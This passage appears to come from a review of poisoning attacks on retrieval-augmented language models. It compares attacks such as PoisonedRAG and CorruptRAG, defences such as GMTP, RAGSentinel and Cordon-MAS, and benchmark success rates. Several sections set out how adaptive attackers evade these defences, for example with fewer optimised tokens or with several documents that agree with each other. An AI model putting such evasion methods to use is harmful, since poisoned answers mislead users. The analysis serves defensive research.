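- InceptionRAG's attacker can send questions and see answers.
- DenialRAG's cannot query the system at all.
- RefineRAG's is "proxy-assisted", meaning that the attacker prepares documents on a public retriever and hopes they will transfer.
- ToxicRAG's does not use the operator's models, but the paper points out that this attacker is not "knowledge-free".
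- TriShieldRAG's knows only the target question.

Quan and colleagues also use the term for the defender, who can send text to the deployed language model and read its replies but cannot see inside it.

Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by listing what Confundo's attacker lacks, including any way to query the system. In this respect, Confundo is closer to PoisonedRAG's black-box setting than to InceptionRAG, although Confundo and InceptionRAG both attack systems whose weights are hidden.

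Testing drafts before publishing can greatly improve an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each draft has an independent 50% chance of misleading a generator. An attacker who first tries five drafts on that generator has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one that works, compared with 50% for an attacker who publishes a single untested draft. Real drafts on the same subject tend to fail for similar reasons, so the actual gain would be smaller. Confundo shows that an attacker can get much of the benefit by practising on other models.

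The meaning of "white-box" also varies. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, a white-box attacker can read the retriever's parameters but cannot modify them, which matches Kim and colleagues' ban on retraining. Mohanty and colleagues similarly use the term for an attacker who can compute the retriever's gradients, but they consider this far more access than an ordinary contributor has. Whether that is true depends on the retriever, since anyone who can edit a wiki can also download Contriever and compute its gradients.

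In their August 2026 survey, Tran and colleagues call insert-only access realistic, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' assumption about documents. The survey's categories of model access fit less well. An attacker who downloads a public retriever but cannot change the operator's copy falls between black-box access, which covers only queries, and white-box access, which includes modifying the model.

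The survey's intermediate category, "gray-box", covers attackers with very different powers. Some prepare documents on a substitute retriever, as in RefineRAG, while others can see the probabilities a generator assigns to each token. The survey also has no category for attackers who cannot query anything, such as those in DenialRAG and Confundo.

PoisonedRAG shows how this can cause confusion. Tran and colleagues list it under white-box poisoning, although only one of its two versions is white-box. Elsewhere they cite it as an example of an attack in which the attacker interacts with the generator through questions and answers, although PoisonedRAG explicitly rules out such interaction.

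Official classifications can divide attacks differently. NIST's taxonomy, as the OECD summarises it, separates supply-chain attacks from indirect prompt injection, which resembles Kim and colleagues' distinction between tampering with a model and giving it text to read. But documents that contain false statements rather than instructions do not fit the usual meaning of prompt injection.

### Comparing success rates

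Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared attacks by running them all on the same system. Their benchmark used five standard question collections and ten expanded versions with additional correct passages, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. The table shows some of their results on Natural Questions, and its last column is for the version with a medium number of additional correct passages.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access to the retriever | Success, standard collection | Success, expanded collection |
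|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | A false answer | None | 62% | 11% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | A false answer | Weights | 64% | 15% |
| CorruptRAG, basic | A false answer | None | 89% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | A false answer | None | 88% | 50% |
| AgentPoison | A refusal | Weights | 99% | 5% |
| BadRAG | A refusal | Weights | 35% | 1% |
| Phantom | A refusal | Weights | 0% | 0% |

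More access did not reliably make attacks more successful. CorruptRAG did better without the retriever's weights than PoisonedRAG did with them. A refusal counts as a success for the last three attacks but as a failure for the others, so ranking all seven by success rate would mix two kinds of harm. Of the 13 attacks in the benchmark, only AgentPoison assumes that the attacker also knows the contents of the knowledge base.

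The additional correct passages changed the results much more than access to the weights did. None of the threat models in the earlier comparison specifies how many passages support the correct answer, because this depends on the knowledge base and the question, not on the attacker. Two studies can therefore describe identical attackers and still test them under very different conditions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues say in their introduction that the basic version of CorruptRAG stays effective on the expanded collections, but on Natural Questions their results support this only for the rewritten version.

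Phantom's result is the most surprising. Chaudhari and colleagues also tested it on Natural Questions, with Contriever and Vicuna 7B, and it made the system refuse 93.3% of questions for each of the triggers "nfl" and "olympics". In the benchmark, it failed every time on all five standard collections. Its retrieval score was zero, so the retriever never selected the poisoned documents. A different retriever or different triggers could explain this, but the reason is not clear from the scores alone.

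The original figure also includes refusals that the poisoned document could not have caused. For "olympics", the retriever missed the document for 16.7% of the questions, so the document could have caused refusals for at most 83.3%. The other refusals, at least ten percentage points, must have occurred without it.

Putting every attack under the same conditions can also take an attack outside its own threat model. CorruptRAG's attacker is supposed to add only one document per question. The benchmark reports an F1 score for retrieval, which normally combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned with the share of poisoned documents that the retriever finds. If the attacker adds M documents, the system retrieves k passages and h of them are poisoned, then

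F1 = 2h / (M + k)

With one added document and five retrieved passages, F1 can be at most 2/6, or 0.33. The benchmark reports 0.95 for the rewritten version of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions. If it calculates F1 in this way, the number of documents added per question must have been nearly equal to the number of passages retrieved. Either the system retrieved only one passage, which would be unusual, or CorruptRAG's attacker added several documents per question.

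*ToxicRAG* equalises the attacks in the opposite direction by allowing every method one document per question. This is fair to single-document attacks but removes much of PoisonedRAG's strength. It also doesn't equalise document length or the number of language model calls each method makes.

ToxicRAG also used very small knowledge bases. For Natural Questions, it indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages, each relevant to one of the 100 target questions, instead of the full 2.7 million. The 100 poisoned documents therefore made up nearly half of the knowledge base. Each one typically competed with only one or two genuine passages about its own question, and the other retrieved passages were about something else. The success rates of 86% to 91% on this collection show that a single document can mislead a generator, but ToxicRAG warns against treating them as results for the full collection.

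The same attack can have very different success rates when only the system changes. Zou and colleagues reported 97% for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues reused the published poisoned documents unchanged and got 79%, and they attribute the lower rate to a different retriever and different language models. Wang and colleagues got 54% with Llama 2 as the generator, and the benchmark reports 62%. A difference of 20 percentage points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one attack is better, or that one attacker's extra access raised the success rate.

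Studies that share a threat model can still report very different success rates. Yu and colleagues take their threat model from Hu and colleagues' Confundo and test documents in the same style. On undefended systems, their attack succeeded 27.5% of the time on average across five collections, ranging from 8.2% on Natural Questions to 62% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Hu and colleagues had reported 88% on questions about Harry Potter. Yu and colleagues retrieved ten passages instead of three, and counted a success only when a language model judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. The two studies also used different questions and generators. None of these conditions is part of the threat model.

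## What the assumption implies for defence

Kim and colleagues' filter uses the retriever to inspect documents, so it depends on the attacker being unable to alter the models. Other defences assume that the attacker adds only a few documents, or controls nothing except documents. These assumptions do not always hold, and even when they do, a defence can fail if the attacker knows how it works.

### How GMTP finds unnatural words

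Kim and colleagues call their filter GMTP, for gradient-based masked token probability. An attacker who optimises a document for retrieval, for example with HotFlip, usually leaves words in it that do not fit together, and GMTP searches for those words. It runs after the retriever has returned its top-k passages and before the generator receives them. For each passage T and question Q, it takes four steps:

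1. It measures how strongly each token affects the similarity score. The influence of a token t is g_t = ‖∇ Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))‖, the length of the gradient with respect to that token's vector.
2. It keeps the tokens with above-average influence, up to a maximum of ten.
3. It hides these tokens one by one. BERT, a small language model trained to fill in gaps, estimates the probability of each hidden token from the text around it.
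4. It averages the five lowest probabilities. If the average is below a threshold, it removes the passage and the next-ranked one takes its place.

The operator calculates the average score for relevant passages from 1,000 training questions and sets the threshold at a tenth of that average. For Natural Questions and the retriever DPR, the average was 22.5%, so the threshold was about 2%. In the tests, genuine passages averaged 18% to 29%, while PoisonedRAG's documents averaged 0.02%.

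The next table shows the results on Natural Questions with DPR as the retriever and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 generator. Kim and colleagues ran two defences for comparison, TrustRAG and RobustRAG. TrustRAG removes passages that are suspiciously similar to each other and checks the rest against the generator's own knowledge. RobustRAG has the generator answer from each passage separately.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without an attack |
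|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 18.0% | 59.5% |
| GMTP | 3.5% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| TrustRAG | 11.5% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| RobustRAG | 54.0% | 26.5% | 38.5% |

GMTP stopped nearly all the attacks and lowered accuracy by only three percentage points when there was no attack. TrustRAG also stopped most of them, but with it the system answered far fewer questions correctly.

GMTP reduced performance more on other data. On MS MARCO with Contriever, accuracy without an attack fell from 71.0% to 59.5%, and a standard measure of how highly the retriever ranks relevant passages fell by a quarter. Kim and colleagues report that GMTP wrongly removes only about 5% of genuine documents, so it seems to remove useful ones disproportionately often. This could be because relevant passages often contain a rare name that matches the question, and rare names are hard for BERT to guess.

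### What GMTP misses

Kim and colleagues used HotFlip to choose 30 tokens for each PoisonedRAG document, which makes the document easy to detect. A simpler filter that uses perplexity to measure the fluency of the whole text also removed 99.6% of these documents. GMTP's advantage was clearer with Adversarial Decoding, one of the two refusal attacks tested. This attack uses a language model to choose words that read naturally. GMTP removed all of the attack's documents that the retriever returned for Natural Questions, while the fluency filter removed only 55%.

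These documents still contain many words chosen to match the question. An appendix to the paper reports tests of PoisonedRAG with fewer such words. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, where the attacker added 1,000 documents for 200 questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Optimised tokens per document | Poisoned documents retrieved | Share that GMTP removed | Poisoned documents left |
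|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | about 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | about 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

With fewer optimised tokens, the retriever returns fewer of the poisoned documents, but more of them get past the filter. An attacker facing GMTP would therefore do better with one optimised token than with 30. The 140 remaining documents average 0.7 per question. Kim and colleagues do not report how often these documents changed the answer, but even one poisoned passage can be enough to change it.

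The GMTP paper attributes the success of the one-token documents to their false text, which reads naturally. It acknowledges that GMTP may struggle with false information or biased news articles that nobody has optimised, but it does not test such documents. It also argues that an attacker who does not optimise a document cannot be sure the retriever will return it. This is only partly reassuring, because Contriever often returned PoisonedRAG's false text without any optimisation.

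GMTP is better suited to attacks that depend on a trigger. None of the Phantom attack's documents reached the top ten with one optimised token. With ten tokens, they did so only five times across the 200 questions, and GMTP removed them every time. A document that must appear for any question containing "iPhone" needs many optimised words, which GMTP can detect. GMTP is therefore most effective against the attacks that benefit most from access to the retriever's weights, and least effective against a plausible false statement about one known question.

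If the attacker has trained the retriever, as in TrojanRAG, a poisoned passage no longer needs unusual words. The words that most affect its retrieval score could then all be easy to predict, in which case GMTP would not remove the passage.

GMTP also needs the retriever's gradients, so an operator that buys its embeddings from a paid service cannot use it in this form.

### Relying on a genuine majority

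RobustRAG, as Kim and colleagues describe it, has the generator write one response per retrieved passage. It then extracts keywords from the responses, discards the less frequent keywords and writes the final answer from the rest. A single poisoned passage can corrupt only one response. The defence works if most of the retrieved passages are genuine, which depends on what the retriever returns as well as on what the attacker adds.

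Even if most of the retrieved passages are genuine, the system may still give the attacker's answer, because many genuine passages do not answer the question. Three poisoned passages out of ten would win a simple vote if only two of the seven genuine ones contained the correct answer.

The results for RobustRAG fit this explanation. In Kim and colleagues' test, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with DPR, where an average of 3.9 of the ten passages were poisoned, and 68% of the time with Contriever, where five were poisoned. Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG with only one poisoned passage in ten. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded between 6% and 18% of the time, depending on the generator, compared with 38% to 40% on undefended systems. The two studies used different generators, but the number of poisoned passages probably explains much of the gap.

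TrustRAG depends on the number of poisoned documents in a different way. Its first stage groups passages by the similarity of their vectors and removes those in an unusually dense group. This can catch five documents that repeat the same claim, but not a single poisoned document. Yu and colleagues tested TrustRAG mostly with one poisoned document per question, written in the style of Confundo, and it lowered the attack's success rate only from 27.5% to 26.0%.

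TrustRAG's effect on accuracy also varies. It lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in Kim and colleagues' test but hardly at all in Quan and colleagues', which used newer generators. TrustRAG's second stage relies on the generator's internal knowledge, which may have been too limited in Llama 2.

Another defence, TRACE, works only if the attacker adds several documents. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's gradients to find the words in each passage that most increase the probability of a reply beginning "Yes, the answer is:". With its balanced settings, TRACE raises an alarm if the same influential phrase recurs in at least four of the five passages and a second check confirms the suspicion. At these settings, it detected about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false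 alarms on 13% of ordinary questions.

TRACE cannot flag a false answer that appears in only one document, so it is a poor defence against CorruptRAG. It can also raise false alarms when genuine sources agree. In a small test on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%.

### RAGSentinel's search for a consensus

RAGSentinel, the defence by Quan and colleagues, looks for agreement in a model's internal vectors instead of in its answers. The operator chooses a second model, the surrogate encoder, and runs it on the question alone to get a vector h₀, then on the question with each passage to get h₁, h₂ and so on. The difference δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀ represents the effect of passage i.

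Next, RAGSentinel discards the dimensions that hardly change, shortens unusually long vectors and subtracts the average of all the differences. Every passage is about roughly the same subject, so this should leave mainly what each one claims about it. If zᵢ is the remaining vector for passage i, the estimated consensus is the geometric median, the point x that minimises

Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median. For the invented values 1, 2, 3, 50 and 60, the median is 3 and the mean is 23.2, so the two extreme values have little effect on the median. If the 3 becomes 70, three of the five values are extreme and the median rises to 50. RAGSentinel scores each passage by its distance from the geometric median and from its nearest neighbours, then gives the generator only the lowest-scoring passages, at most half of the total.

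Quan and colleagues prove that this keeps only genuine passages if fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the genuine ones are close together, and the poisoned ones are far enough from them. The last condition limits the guarantee because it assumes that the encoder already separates false claims from true ones, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may not do so for every false document.

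RAGSentinel reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions from about 40% to between 3% and 6% when one passage in ten was poisoned. With two poisoned passages, the success rate stayed below 14% on all three collections. But with about four or more, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Four out of ten is still a minority, so RAGSentinel became unreliable before the number of poisoned passages reached the limit in the proof.

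Discarding half the passages can also remove useful evidence. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and no attack, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% on Natural Questions, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO.

### When the majority is poisoned

Mohanty and colleagues measured the effect of increasing the share of poisoned passages. Their defence, TriShieldRAG, has three layers. The first screens each document for suspicious features, such as a copy of the target question. The second ranks the retrieved passages by a trust score based on their source, their similarity to the question and their overlap in vocabulary with the other passages. The third gives the same passages to three language models, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, and accepts an answer if at least two agree. If no two agree, it drops the third of the passages with the lowest trust scores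 and tries once more.

Mohanty and colleagues expected the shared-vocabulary score to favour genuine passages as long as these were the majority. In their measurements, the score began to favour poisoned passages once these made up 21% of the total on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. Poisoned documents written for one question repeat the same claim, so they tend to share more words than independent articles do. The threshold is higher on MS MARCO because its short web texts already resemble each other. Their formula for predicting the threshold failed on MS MARCO, and they recommend measuring the threshold for each collection.

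They then fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that TriShieldRAG received. The attacker had left the copied question out of these passages, so the first layer did not block them. The table shows the results for 100 questions from Natural Questions, with agreement among the three models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attacker's answer given | Agreement among the models |
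|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models often gave the attacker's answer even when only two of the five passages were poisoned. They agreed most when all five were poisoned and almost every answer was wrong.

A vote among models helps when they make different mistakes. If three models were each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, at least two would be wrong on the same question about 22% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the vote would still be wrong 30% of the time. TriShieldRAG's models came from three companies, but they all read the same passages, so the same false text could mislead them together. RobustRAG avoids this problem by answering from each passage separately.

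The third layer also did some harm when there was no attack. The models sometimes phrased the same fact differently, TriShieldRAG treated this as disagreement, and the second attempt discarded a genuine passage for 11 of the 100 questions.

### Keeping retrieved text away from the model that answers

The attacker in Kim and colleagues' threat model controls documents but not the system prompt, the user's question or the software between the models. Cordon-MAS, the defence by Yu and colleagues, uses this limit by preventing the model that writes the answer from reading any retrieved text. It divides the work among four components:

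- The Extractor reads the passages and turns them into short structured claims, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a source.
- The Auditor compares the claims without seeing the original passages.
- The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient to answer the question.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from those claims alone.

The Auditor gives each claim a risk score

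R = I × (1 − S)

where I is how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims from other documents about the same subject that agree with it. It rejects claims that score above 0.65. For example, a claim with an influence of 0.9 and support of 0.1 scores 0.81, so the Auditor rejects it. With support of 0.5, the same claim would score 0.45 and pass.

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on 50 questions from each of five collections. With Cordon-MAS, the attack succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% without a defence and 14.3% with RobustRAG. They also instructed an ordinary generator to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. On two of the collections, this lowered the success rate only from 34% to 24%. The model's reasoning sometimes identified a contradiction, but the model still gave the false answer.

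The drawback of Cordon-MAS is that it often declines to answer. Without an attack, it answered 60% of the questions on average, and only 40% on HotpotQA. Between 78% and 86% of its answers were correct, compared with 46% to 67% for the undefended system. Overall, Cordon-MAS answered about 49% of all questions correctly and the undefended system about 53%. An operator would lose few correct answers and replace many wrong ones with refusals, which could be a good trade for a medical assistant. Cordon-MAS also makes three or four language model calls per question and takes 2.2 times as long.

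The risk score may explain some of the refusals. A correct claim that appears in only one passage has no support from the others, just like a lone false claim. If it also strongly influences the answer, the Auditor rejects it. Yu and colleagues give another reason for the low rate on HotpotQA. Its questions often require combining facts from two documents, but the Extractor processes each document separately and can miss the connection.

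Yu and colleagues credit the results to separating the answering model from the retrieved text, but their component tests suggest that comparing sources matters more. Without the Auditor, the attack succeeded 41% of the time on average, compared with 27.5% against the undefended system in the main test. These figures are not exactly comparable because they come from different runs, and the attack succeeded against the complete system 6% of the time in the component tests but 2.1% in the main test. Still, separation might not be enough, because turning a passage into a structured claim removes its persuasive language and any instructions, but the claim will still name the wrong head of OpenAI if the passage does.

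The attack's success rate against Cordon-MAS also varied from 2.0% to 26.5% across two samples of questions from SciFact, the collection of scientific claims.

An attacker who could also change the user's question could bypass these checks, because the Synthesizer presumably has to read the question to answer it.

### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. The guide to testing defences by Carlini and colleagues recommends testing against such an attacker, because a defence that stops older attacks may fail once someone studies it. Mohanty and colleagues point to a long history of such failures in machine learning. In one review of nine defences accepted at a single conference, seven relied on a weakness in the usual attack method, and attacks designed for those seven broke them.

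The TriShieldRAG defence reduced the success rate of the published PoisonedRAG documents on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. Nearly all of this reduction came from one rule in its first layer, which gave a document 0.5 points for containing the exact target question, enough for the layer to block it. Mohanty and colleagues then removed the copied question and gave the documents ordinary titles. The first layer blocked none of the 500 documents on any of the three collections, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 56% with no defence.

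On Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG reduced the success rate of the attacker's better option by 17 percentage points, far less than the original result suggested. An attacker facing an undefended system would keep the question and succeed 79% of the time, while one facing TriShieldRAG would leave it out and succeed 62% of the time. On HotpotQA, the same comparison gives 89% and 85%. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the defence did more harm than good on Natural Questions and that leaving out the question has no downside for the attacker. Their results do not quite support this, because leaving it out lowered the attack's success against an undefended system from 79% to 56%.

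Quan and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks on RAGSentinel. The attacker knew every step of the method and selected documents to try to evade a particular step, for example by staying close to the estimated consensus. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate rose from 8% to at most 11%. However, this attacker could not run the surrogate encoder or see which documents RAGSentinel removed.

A defender cannot easily keep a public encoder out of the attacker's reach. BGE-M3, Quan and colleagues' default, is public, and an attacker could practise on it and a few other popular encoders. Quan and colleagues leave open what would happen if the attacker could query the right encoder. An attacker who knows about RAGSentinel could also exploit that knowledge more simply, by adding enough documents to take four or five of the ten places.

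Yu and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks on Cordon-MAS. The most effective used several poisoned documents that supported each other. Their claims passed the Auditor 70.3% of the time and got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. The Auditor treats agreement between documents as a sign of truth, and an attacker who writes several documents can make them agree. Contradictory evidence meant to confuse the Gate got through 32.7% of the time, and isolated false claims written to look ordinary 16.7%.

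In another test, Yu and colleagues added five CorruptRAG documents per question and gave the Auditor an extra check against the language model's own knowledge. The attack still succeeded on 26% of the SciFact questions, compared with 62% on the undefended system. It never succeeded on Natural Questions, perhaps because the model could already answer more of those questions correctly.

Kim and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat GMTP. Their test with one optimised token per document comes closest, since an attacker who knew about GMTP would use fewer such tokens. A stronger test would use words that raise the similarity score and are also easy for BERT to predict. BERT is public, so an attacker could use it to check each draft before publishing.

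### Making it harder to add documents

Operators can also try to keep attackers from adding documents, most directly by restricting who may write to the knowledge base. If only vetted staff can add text, an outsider no longer fits the threat model, although a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account still does. Quan and colleagues recommend access control and monitoring alongside RAGSentinel, but they did not measure how much either would help.

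Restricting writers is not practical for a system built to search the open web. It can instead limit how many of the retrieved passages come from the same source, which Mohanty and colleagues suggested but did not test. This might work, since in their results the attacker's answer appeared 99% of the time when all five passages were poisoned and 13% of the time when only one was. An attacker could get around the limit by publishing on several sites or under several names, and CorruptRAG needs only one document anyway.

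Any limit of this kind depends on provenance, a record of where each document came from. Both Mohanty and colleagues and Yu and colleagues argue for using it, because it is evidence from outside the text. TriShieldRAG's trust score is

trust = 0.45 × source + 0.35 × shared vocabulary + 0.20 × relevance

with each part between 0 and 1, and the system drops passages that score below 0.35. A passage from a fully trusted source scores at least 0.45, so this layer can never drop it. This protects accurate documents, but it equally protects a false one that carries a trusted label. If the label says only "Wikipedia", for example, a vandal's edit gets the same score as the rest of the article. A useful record would have to identify the individual edit and its author.

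Mohanty and colleagues labelled the poisoned documents as poisoned in their experiments, which gave provenance an unrealistic advantage because a real operator would not know which documents to label. Even so, when four of the five passages were poisoned, the most trusted one was poisoned for 32% of the questions from Natural Questions and 63% of those from HotpotQA. Mohanty and colleagues propose cryptographic signatures to prevent forged labels, but a signature can prove only who supplied a document, not that its contents are true.

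Provenance can also help after an attack. An operator who finds one false document could search for everything else from the same account and delete it.

Delaying the indexing of recent edits has the best evidence of the three measures. Carlini and colleagues estimated that Wikipedia's editors catch about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. They proposed a one-day wait for Wikipedia's published copies, and the operator of a RAG system could do the same by holding new text for a day and indexing only what is still in the source.

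Waiting a day before using new edits would help less against plausible edits that nobody notices. The system would also be a day behind on genuine news, which matters more for an assistant that answers questions about elections than for one that explains chemistry. Waiting also doesn't protect against a page on the attacker's own website.
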